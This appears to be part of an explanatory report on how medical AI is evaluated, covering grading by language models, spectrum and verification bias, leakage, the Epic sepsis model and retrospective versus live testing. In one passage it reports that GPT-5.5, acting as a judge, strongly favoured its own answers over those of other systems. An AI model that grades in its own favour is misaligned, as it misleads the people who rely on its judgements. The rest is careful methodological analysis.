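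These percentages don't measure how often patients were injured. The automated grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor answering a colleague's question might not consider part of the job. The grading could also have missed some omissions, because the list of options came from eight LLMs and might lack an essential step that all eight overlooked. The cases were outpatient problems, mostly of low urgency, and Wu and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for patients in hospital.

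University, federal and foundation grants funded NOHARM. Three members of its team have consulted for Google, which makes some of the models tested. NOHARM is more independent evidence on lookup tools than Feng and colleagues' study, because no maker of these tools had the role in NOHARM that OpenEvidence had in that study.

Like the missing tests in KlinikeBench, these omissions are hard for a reviewing doctor to catch. The doctor can see a wrong dose in the answer, but nothing in the answer or its references shows that a step is missing.

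### Grading by language models

NOHARM produced too many answers for physicians to mark, so LLMs marked them. One model split each answer into separate actions and matched them to the specialists' list, and another checked the matches. To validate the LLM grading, Wu and colleagues had three physicians make 1,410 of the same judgements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.80 between the LLM grader and the physicians, about the same as among the physicians themselves (0.78).

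For HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark related to HealthBench, physicians also wrote the criteria. They reviewed and settled a separate set for each task. For the enoxaparin question, the criteria might include giving the once-daily dose and asking about past reactions to heparin. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the benchmark's 525 tasks were chosen from 15,079 candidate conversations with clinicians, and that 190 physicians from 26 specialties contributed. The selected tasks are 3.5% of the candidates, so a score measures performance on those tasks, not on everything clinicians ask.

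Such criteria make grading easier for an LLM, because it only has to decide whether the answer contains a particular point. But a dangerous statement that no criterion covers may not lower the system's score. Feng and colleagues preferred side-by-side comparison for a similar reason, arguing that using fixed criteria means deciding in advance what makes an answer good.

LLMs do less well when they have to supply the medical judgement themselves. Feng and colleagues gave three LLMs the same pairs of answers as the specialists and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three did not help (−0.07). These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because with only four systems, swapping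 two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by about 0.33, and the specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy. The LLMs and the specialists usually agreed on which system was best.

Scores for single answers may be even less dependable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, although each judge was consistent with itself. A 4 out of 5 from one model may therefore mean something different from a 4 from another.

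*Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) compared a Long COVID chatbot with OpenEvidence on 50 questions. The chatbot's developers ran the comparison and had GPT-4o grade the answers, which is a reason to discount the results. The averages were 4.31 and 4.27 out of 5, a difference too small to matter. Three of OpenEvidence's answers received the lowest possible score on at least one measure. A physician would have to read those three to find out whether they were dangerous or GPT-4o was mistaken.

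### Reading an answer and acting on it unread

These tests offer some reassurance when a clinician reads the answer. The references are usually real, and in NOHARM even the worst system's plans carried less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six of the cases. Plans scored higher when the physicians could consult GPT-5.4. The physicians left out many of its good suggestions, and would have scored even higher if they had adopted all its recommendations. But GPT-5.4's own plans also lacked points that the physicians had thought of, so replacing the physicians with the model would have lost those points. The study compared only written plans, and nobody treated a patient based on them.

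The doctor reading the answer also does work that the tests do not measure. In the enoxaparin example, the doctor chose to ask about the dose, knows that the patient once reacted to heparin, and can decide not to give the drug. Feng and colleagues drew half of their OpenEvidence questions from those with no patient information, so a grader could judge an answer to one of these excellent without knowing whether it suited a particular patient. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence's answers, told Spichak that "it would be crazy if I actually followed every recommendation".

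A system that ordered the injection itself would have to recognise that the kidney failure affects the dose, find the heparin reaction in the record, and stop and call someone when it should. A hospital can't estimate how often it would fail at these tasks by testing its answers to questions that doctors have already thought to ask. NOHARM comes closest to testing this because its graders assess a whole plan for a described patient, but a doctor had still examined that patient, chosen what to report and written the question.

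## How does the choice of cases change the result?

The same AI system can detect 90% of cases of a disease in one group of patients and under 80% in another. Ransohoff and Feinstein explained why in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978, describing a problem later named "spectrum bias." They warned that a test can look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of patients, both with the disease and without it. Their two examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors used to look for bacterial infection. Both tests seemed promising at first but later disappointed.

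### Severity and sensitivity

Suppose an AI that reads chest scans finds 95% of advanced lung cancers and 70% of early ones. (These numbers, like those in the next two tables, are invented.) If 80% of the cancers in a study are advanced, the AI's sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If 30% of the cancers in a clinic are advanced, its sensitivity is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%. For every 1,000 people with cancer, the same software misses 100 in the study and 225 in the clinic.

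The mix of cases can also determine whether doctors or the AI perform better in a comparison. For example, if doctors find fewer advanced cancers than the AI but more early ones, the AI could have the higher overall detection rate in a study of mostly advanced cancers and the lower rate in a study of mostly early ones.

| | Sensitivity in the study (80% advanced) | Sensitivity in the clinic (30% advanced) |
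|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 77.5% |
| Doctors | 88% | 83% |

The study would support a claim that the AI is at least as good as the doctors. A clinic that replaced its doctors with the AI because of this claim would miss 55 more cancers per 1,000.

Specificity varies in the same way, because some people without a disease look much more like patients than others do. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains this with diseases that doctors define by a cut-off, such as diabetes and blood glucose. Every measurement has some error, so a test is more likely to misclassify people close to the cut-off than people far from it. In one simulated population, 20% of people were ill and many were near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another, 20% were also ill, but the sick and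 the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

### Prevalence and predictive value

As the embolism example showed, positive predictive value falls when a disease is rarer. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

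The table applies the formula to a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients in each of two settings.

| | Half the patients are ill | 2% of the patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the AI flags them | 450 | 18 |
| Well, but the AI flags them | 50 | 98 |
| Ill, but the AI clears them | 50 | 2 |
| Well, and the AI clears them | 450 | 882 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 90% | 16% |
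| Chance that a clearance is right | 90% | 99.8% |

In the second setting, five flags in six are false alarms. The figure for cleared patients mostly reflects how few people were ill, so it is not a strong argument for letting the AI send people home without review. A program that cleared everyone would be right 98% of the time. In both settings, the AI misses one ill patient in ten.

Recalculating predictive values for a hospital's own prevalence corrects only part of the error, because severity usually changes with prevalence. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test developed among hospital patients will typically have lower sensitivity but higher specificity in primary care. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. An AI that moves from a study with many sick patients to an ordinary clinic may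 therefore raise fewer false alarms and miss more disease than the recalculation predicts.

### How much weak designs inflate accuracy

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect of such choices in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, which covered 218 evaluations of tests from 184 studies. Only 15 evaluations met all eight of their criteria for good design.

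They compared studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It is the odds that the test flags someone with the disease, divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. The embolism AI described earlier has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so these odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, and the ratio is 36.

Lijmer and colleagues compared different studies of the same diagnostic tests. Studies that recruited people who already had the disease and a separate group of controls had diagnostic odds ratios on average 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the embolism AI's ratio to 108 would be like raising its reported sensitivity from 90% to 96%, with specificity unchanged. Studies that did not describe their patients also had higher ratios, by a factor of 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7).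 Other differences between the studies may explain part of these gaps. The tests also predate today's AI, although the mechanism is not specific to older tests.

*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) examined the same question using newer reviews, each covering at least ten studies. Both teams found no significant effect for some flaws. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of these biases, offers an explanation: the odds ratio hardly changes when a flaw raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. If the embolism AI had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its odds ratio would still be 36, even though it would miss twice as many clots. Finding no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

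Researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately also can't calculate predictive values directly, as UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out. The proportion of participants who are ill reflects the researchers' choice rather than how common the disease is.

### Published puzzles

Many studies of LLMs, including those of o1-preview and Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, use the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), which tested a model on them, describes them as "diagnostic puzzles" that do not represent common clinical work. Buckley, Conci and colleagues built the largest collection, CPC-Bench, from 7,102 conferences going back to 1923 (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, 2025). Its main diagnostic tasks use 377 recent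 cases, apparently the same ones used for the o3 result that Emanuel and colleagues cite.

Puzzle cases can raise or lower a model's score. A model may score lower on them than on ordinary patients because they feature rare diseases, or common diseases with unusual symptoms. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, had LLMs question simulated patients and found a similar difference. Accuracy averaged over 50% on cases adapted from medical exams and under 35% on cases from published case reports.

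On the other hand, using published cases pushes the AI's score up, because each case has an established diagnosis and a write-up with enough facts for an expert to discuss it. On a real ward, some patients leave without a firm diagnosis, and some records lack the fact that would have settled it.

The effect on comparisons with doctors is easier to predict. Diagnosing rare diseases takes wide reading, which is where an LLM has its greatest advantage over a general physician. If both would recognise an ordinary pneumonia, a study of puzzling cases will show a larger gap between them than there would be on the ward.

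### Closed lists and unclear cases

A study can also include only patients with certain diseases. Every patient in Ferber and colleagues' test of the MIRA agent had one of eight diagnoses. A closed list raises accuracy because it excludes patients with other diseases and because a system that has the list can guess from it. If the eight diagnoses were equally common, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Suppose a system recognises only the diseases on its list and correctly diagnoses about 88% of the patients who have them. In a clinic where one patient in five has some other disease, it would correctly diagnose at most about 70% of all patients.

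Researchers often exclude patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain, because they can't grade an answer without knowing the correct one. But patients who were hard for doctors to diagnose are likely to be hard for the AI too, so excluding them usually raises the measured accuracy.

S-Detect, an AI that Samsung builds into ultrasound machines, classifies thyroid nodules (common lumps in a gland in the neck) as possibly benign or possibly malignant. *S-Detect Software vs. EU-TIRADS Classification* tested it on 133 nodules in patients referred for thyroid surgery. The study included a nodule only if a laboratory had examined the removed tissue or a needle biopsy had given an unambiguous result. S-Detect classified about 85% of the nodules correctly. But according to Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, about 15% to 30% of thyroid biopsies give an indeterminate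 result, and many low-risk nodules are never biopsied.

The published percentages imply that about half of the 133 nodules were cancers. S-Detect's positive predictive value, the share of flagged nodules that were cancers, was 81.9%. If 10% of nodules were cancers (an illustrative figure), the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 34%. The study's high share of cancers is not unusual. In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of S-Detect in distinguishing benign and malignant thyroid nodules*, 41% of the nodules were malignant, whereas most nodules that doctors see are benign.

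When a paper reports its exclusions, readers can calculate how much they could have changed the result. Buckley and colleagues tested the AI system Dr. CaBot on referral letters for patients with undiagnosed, mostly rare diseases. They excluded 12 of the 84 letters because they were too short or had no established diagnosis. The system named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 of the remaining 72 (64%). If it had failed on all 12 excluded letters, its score would have been 46 of 84 (55%).

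### Poor images and missing healthy patients

Begg and McNeil (1988) listed the omission of uninterpretable tests among the main biases in studies of new radiological methods. Suppose an AI correctly reads 90% of 900 clear scans, and the researchers discarded another 100 because of blurring or movement. If those 100 count as failures, accuracy drops to 81%. The AI could still be useful if it reliably recognised bad scans and passed them to a doctor, but the hospital would then need a doctor for a tenth of the patients.

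Image quality can affect an AI's accuracy even when every image is readable. Li and Wang describe an experiment by Assaad and colleagues, who photographed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells with a laboratory scanner and with a smartphone. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the AI ranks a randomly chosen diseased sample above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.978 for the scanner images and 0.895 for the smartphone images. Varying the colours in the training images raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960, so developers can sometimes fix such a weakness once they know about it.

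Leaving out healthy patients hides false alarms. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases included only patients the hospital had admitted, so their study can't show how often o1 would admit someone who could have gone home. Adding obviously healthy people isn't enough to fix this. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe two hypothetical studies of a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In the first, the infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. The second tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients had a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time on the first study's figures, but only 50% on the second's. On the second study's figures, half the antibiotics prescribed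 after positive results would go to people without the infection.

Difficult controls can have the opposite effect, making a system look less accurate than it would be in routine use. If researchers fill a study with benign nodules that look like cancers, specificity will be lower than in an ordinary clinic. Such a study can still be useful for testing how the system handles hard cases.

### Cases from the training data

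An LLM's training data may have included the test cases and their answers. This raises its score, but the advantage disappears with new patients. Developers usually keep training data secret, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that it included the cases.

Buckley and colleagues found that the models scored similarly on older cases and on cases that appeared after each model's training data ended. Brodeur and colleagues ran a smaller check and also found no clear drop on newer cases. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' success, but it could still have a modest effect, because the newer cases may have been easier or harder for other reasons.

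Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, tested 12 models on original and altered diagnostic questions in Chinese. Each score is the average of how often the right diagnosis came first, in the top three and in the top five. GPT-5 scored 73.76 on the original public questions and 74.29 after the researchers altered them with an existing method that mainly rephrases questions, so its score did not depend on the exact wording.

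Zhang and colleagues then generated new cases with misleading details. For example, a patient with sinusitis might insist that the problem was gum disease and describe the symptoms in everyday language. GPT-5's score fell to 67.67, a relative drop of 8%, and the other models lost between 8% and 15% of their original scores. They present their method partly as a remedy for memorisation, but the new cases were also harder, so the drop cannot measure how much the models had memorised. The rephrasing result doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a model that remembered a case might recognise its facts in different words. Together with CPC-Bench, the results suggest that tidy test cases inflate scores more than memorisation does.

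### Which facts the system receives

Researchers select information as well as patients. The person who writes a case summary often knows the diagnosis already, or at least which findings turned out to matter. A complete summary therefore raises accuracy compared with a real consultation, where somebody has to decide what to ask.

Zhan and colleagues gave 15 LLMs the same 468 cases in two forms. In one, the model received the whole record. In the other, it received only the patient's basic details and main complaint, and had to obtain the rest by questioning a simulated patient and requesting examinations and tests. Accuracy was on average 12.75 percentage points lower when the models had to gather information themselves. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with the full record, fell from 65.2% to 49.4%.

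Many answers that had been fully correct became plainly wrong rather than partly correct. The models had less information but did not answer more cautiously. Zhan and colleagues attribute the errors to poor questions and to settling on a diagnosis too early. The quality of the evidence behind the answers fell by 24.36%, more than accuracy did, so a doctor reviewing the answers would also have had weaker evidence for judging them.

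The size of the drop depends on the simulator. It gave no information when asked something like "Tell me everything", whereas a real patient might mention something important without being asked. Some of the models were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. In Fang and colleagues' more recent benchmark, GPT-5.4 did better when it questioned the patient. Zhan and colleagues compared each model only with itself, and doctors would presumably do worse with less information too. Their study is good evidence that scores from full records overstate what many models can do in a consultation, but it doesn't show that a doctor would do better.

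Results on CPC-Bench were similar. Buckley and colleagues divided each published case into successive events, such as the months at home before the patient came to hospital. After the first event, o3's list of diagnoses included the right one in 27% of cases. By the fifth, that figure was 28 percentage points higher. Much of the model's success therefore depended on information that doctors had gathered by examining and testing the patient.

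Doctors' written suspicions can also help an AI system reach the diagnosis. Dr. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene for 64% of the patients with undiagnosed diseases, but for only 8 (31%) of a subset of 26 whose referral letters did not mention the diagnosis. The second figure better indicates how the system would do if no doctor had already thought of the answer.

In ultrasound, the operator selects the images that the AI analyses. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, tested S-Detect in live use at a hospital in Copenhagen. Twenty operators, from final-year medical students to senior trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, each scanned the same five patients. They chose the frame they thought showed the nodule best and ran the AI on it. S-Detect's average accuracy was 71.3%, but it ranged from 40% to 100%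 depending on the operator.

With five patients, that range means two to five correct answers. Only one of the patients had cancer, and S-Detect recognised it in 15% of scans. A program that called every nodule benign would have been right 80% of the time. The AI did no better with images from the most experienced group than with those from students, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Seeing the AI's answer did not improve the operators' biopsy decisions.

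*Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later reported an accuracy of 89.6% for the same product on 115 nodules from past cases. The 18-point gap between the two studies doesn't measure the effect of live scanning, because the patients differed. Three of the five patients in Copenhagen had nodules in the highest-risk ultrasound category, and two of those three nodules were benign, which made them hard cases. Five other patients could easily have given a different average. The variation between operators is more informative, because they all scanned the same patients. A hospital that let S-Detect decide without review would still depend on the skill and judgement of whoever took the image.

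### Checking a patient-flow diagram

Many papers on diagnostic accuracy include a patient-flow diagram. It shows how many patients the researchers considered, how many they excluded at each step and why, and how many received both the AI's result and the reference standard. For the information the AI received and the dates of the cases, a reader has to turn to the methods section. The diagram and the table of patient characteristics that usually comes with it should answer these questions:

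- Did the researchers enrol everyone who arrived with the same symptom, or did they recruit sick and healthy people separately?
- How many patients did they exclude because the diagnosis was unclear, the image was poor or the AI gave no answer? What would the accuracy be if all of those counted as errors?
- What share of the remaining patients had the disease, and how many of them had it in an early or mild form? How does that compare with the hospital that wants to use the system?
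- What was wrong with the patients who did not have the disease? Could a doctor have confused their condition with it?
- Did the patients whom the AI cleared have the same reference test as those whom it flagged?

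## What goes wrong when AI is graded against past records?

A medical record contains what clinicians chose to ask, examine and write down. When a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, the record will usually include the symptoms that raised the suspicion, the scan that confirmed or ruled it out and the diagnosis, but when nobody suspects one, it may include none of these. A system tested on past records therefore relies on clinicians' choices about what to ask, examine and record, which it would have to make itself if nobody supervised it.

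Records usually also supply the correct answers. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) point out in *Synthetic Hospital* that a chart contains only what clinicians documented, so when a model's answer differs from the chart, researchers can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or the chart was incomplete. They avoided this problem by inventing 1,268 patients based on medical exam questions, so that they knew the diagnoses in advance. The best of ten models scored 0.73 out of 1 at listing a patient's diagnoses. Seven physicians averaged about the same on a matched subset, and the best physician scored 0.89. Because the patients were invented, though, the study can't show what a hospital's own doctors overlook.

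### Patients who never had the definitive test

When doctors mainly test the patients whom the AI flags, verification bias can make it look far more sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and an AI flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors give the definitive test to all 170 flagged patients but to only a tenth of the other 830, chosen at random. On average, they will find only 2 of the 20 ill patients the AI missed, so a study that counts only tested patients will put its sensitivity at about 98% (80 of 82) instead of 80%.

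| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared and tested | 2 | 81 |
| Cleared and never tested | 18 | 729 |

Researchers who count only the tested patients will find 82 ill people, 80 of whom the AI flagged. Its sensitivity appears to be 98% but is really 80%, because 18 of the 20 ill patients it missed were never tested. The same count understates specificity, which appears to be 47% (81 of 171) but is really 90% (810 of 900).

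Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the tested patients in each group to estimate how many of the whole group are ill:

sensitivity = (share ill among tested flagged patients × number flagged) ÷ (share ill among tested flagged patients × number flagged + share ill among tested cleared patients × number cleared)

In this example, the calculation is (80/170 × 170) ÷ (80/170 × 170 + 2/83 × 830), or 80 ÷ (80 + 20), which gives the true figure of 80%.

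The correction works only if the tested patients resemble the untested ones with the same AI result, but doctors rarely choose whom to test at random. If they had tested the 83 cleared patients who looked sickest, and 10 of the 20 missed patients were among them, the formula would give a sensitivity of 44%. Small numbers also make the correction unreliable. By chance, the 83 could easily have included one missed patient or four, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 89% or 67%, respectively.

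In a study of past records, doctors chose whom to test based on their own suspicions, long before the AI assessed the cases. A patient with a clot whom nobody scanned is counted as not having one. If the AI flags that patient, researchers record a false alarm, and if it clears the patient, they record a correct answer, even though the AI missed the same clot as the doctors. A hospital that wants to stop reviewing cleared patients needs to know how many of them are ill, and past records are least informative about those patients.

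### Graders who have seen the AI's answer

Sometimes the AI's output influences the reference standard, which is called incorporation bias. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI on photographs of the mouths of 602 people in Taiwan. The AI marked lesions green, yellow or red, with red meaning that a specialist should see the patient. Three specialists who knew the AI's colours then set the reference standard from the same photographs.

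The specialists confirmed that 12 of the 68 lesions the AI had marked red were high-risk, and they found four high-risk lesions that it had not marked red. That gives the AI a sensitivity of 75% (12 of 16) and a positive predictive value of 18%. The specialists rejected the other 56 red markings, so they did not simply accept the AI's answers. It is harder to know how closely they looked at photographs in which the AI had found nothing. If they overlooked two more high-risk lesions, the true sensitivity would be 67% (12 of 18).

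Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may have agreed with the AI more often because they knew its output. No one systematically took biopsies, so a cancer that looked harmless to both the AI and the specialists would not count as a miss. Even without accounting for these problems, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 51% to 90%, because there were only 16 high-risk lesions.

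Researchers can avoid most of this problem by having the specialists commit to a diagnosis before they see any other answer, as Bassett and colleagues did in Johannesburg.

### Wrong diagnoses in the record

Many studies treat the discharge diagnosis or the billing code as the correct answer. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that billing codes identify only about 68% of hospital admissions caused by the side effects of certain cancer drugs. Clinicians who checked some of Microsoft's emergency cases found that the recorded diagnosis can be wrong too.

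Errors in the recorded diagnoses can lower or raise an AI's score. Suppose the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 15 of 100 patients. A system that was right about all 100 would score 85%. A system that had learned from similar records to repeat the doctors' mistakes could score 100%. If researchers also compare the AI with the treating doctors who made the recorded diagnoses, those doctors will score 100% by definition.

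### Clues from later in the stay

A doctor who strongly suspects an embolism may start heparin while the patient waits for a scan. If a model's inputs include the heparin order, it will easily "predict" the embolism, but only because a doctor already suspected it, a problem researchers call leakage.

Some leakage comes from information recorded after the decision being tested, such as a day-six discharge summary in a test of the AI's day-one diagnosis. Researchers can remove it by cutting off the record at the moment of the decision. But that cutoff does not remove the heparin order if the doctor wrote it a minute earlier, or a presumptive diagnosis in a triage note, like those in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases. An AI used before any clinician had seen the patient would have neither clue.

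### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of these errors is a risk score for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which makes record software for US hospitals, released the score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

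The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two problems with how Epic defined sepsis cases and their onset. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill for it in different ways. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

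In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the score missed about 1,700 of 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

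Epic replied that the model would probably have caught 183 patients (7% of the sepsis cases) whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, Healthcare IT News reported. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. So much of the gap between their results came from the reference standard.

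*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the score and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's poor result was not unusual.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the accuracy of Epic's sepsis score depended on clinicians already suspecting the illness. The score's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers also removed predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic pointed to hospitals that had reported better patient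 outcomes with the model.

Epic has since replaced the model behind these results with a second version, released in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data and which uses Sepsis-3, the current international definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on live data from 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version, running unseen in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also depends far less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did. It still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

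The model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 60% also excludes some of the hardest patients, those who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

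Two of the biases described above may also remain. Patients counted as sepsis cases only if they had a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ failure, so the study leaves out untreated sepsis. Staff could also see the alerts and may have ordered cultures because of them, which would have made some predictions count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old version had also been sending alerts, so the comparison can't show what the rate would have been without any.

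The recorded time of onset matters too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, given vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases, would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. For such a patient, an alert four hours before that point would look early but come three hours too late to change the decision. In the four health systems, however, where researchers could see what clinicians actually did, the median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis.

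Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts patients or predictions. Version 2 recalculates its score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The first figure measures how well the model identifies patients who will develop sepsis at some point in their stay. The second is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding whether to act on the current score.

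By Epic's count in August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### The same system on past and live data

Few teams have tested the same hospital system on both past records and new ones. Gallifant and colleagues did this in Boston with an LLM system that searches clinical notes for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs. They measured its performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and equals 1 for a perfect system. On 263 past notes, the system scored 0.92 at detecting current side effects. The researchers then ran it on 884 new notes over three months in 2025 in a silent trial, which had no effect on patients' care. Its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past side effects.

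Those figures are not quite comparable, because the live ones also cover the severity of the side effect, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. The scores for identifying only whether the clinician blamed the drug are more comparable, and they fell from 0.92–0.94 on past notes to 0.77 on live ones.

Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to newer note templates, different documentation habits and a wider range of patients. Their method probably contributed too. They compared many combinations of models and designs on the same 263 notes and reported the best one, and a combination chosen this way usually does worse on new data. The system extracts what clinicians wrote and does not diagnose anyone, so even the live score doesn't measure whether it would detect a side effect that no clinician had written down.

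The cause of a similar drop at a National Health Service trust in England was easier to find. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* compared two models that forecast which patients would need intensive care after planned surgery. The fuller model also used information from the assessment before surgery. Those fields were mostly complete in the past records, but many were still empty in the live data, apparently because staff filled them in later. The fuller model lost more performance than the simpler one when it went live.

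Past records don't always favour the AI. The trust's existing way of planning beds seemed better than the models on past records, but the simple model was better when tested on live data.

### Grading by physicians who had examined the patient

Reviewers who work from a record can check whether a plan fits what someone wrote down, but not whether the patient had a symptom that nobody asked about. Two earlier studies of LLM advice in working clinics, including a trial in Kenya, relied on such reviewers. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this limitation matters by also having physicians who had examined the same patients grade the care plans. The study took place in two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025.

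In each of 660 visits, a community health worker questioned and examined the patient and drafted a plan. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. Next, a clinic physician saw the patient independently and decided on the treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician later graded both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which one was written after the LLM's comments. In the early weeks, a software error meant that physicians always saw the unassisted version first, so the blinded comparison uses only the 491 visits after the researchers fixed the error.

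After getting the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, and in 95% of visits they said that the LLM had helped them give better care.

The clinic physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans. With the AI's advice, the share was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 2, so a large benefit on this measure is unlikely. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

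Academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. They had the clinic physicians' notes and the test results but had never met the patients. The table compares the two groups of graders on these patients.

| | Academic physicians, who read the notes | Clinic physicians, who had examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error before the AI's advice | 63% | 93% |
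| Change after the advice | Down 16 points | Down 4 points, not significant |
| Unassisted plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Assisted plan judged less harmful | About 38% | About 34% |

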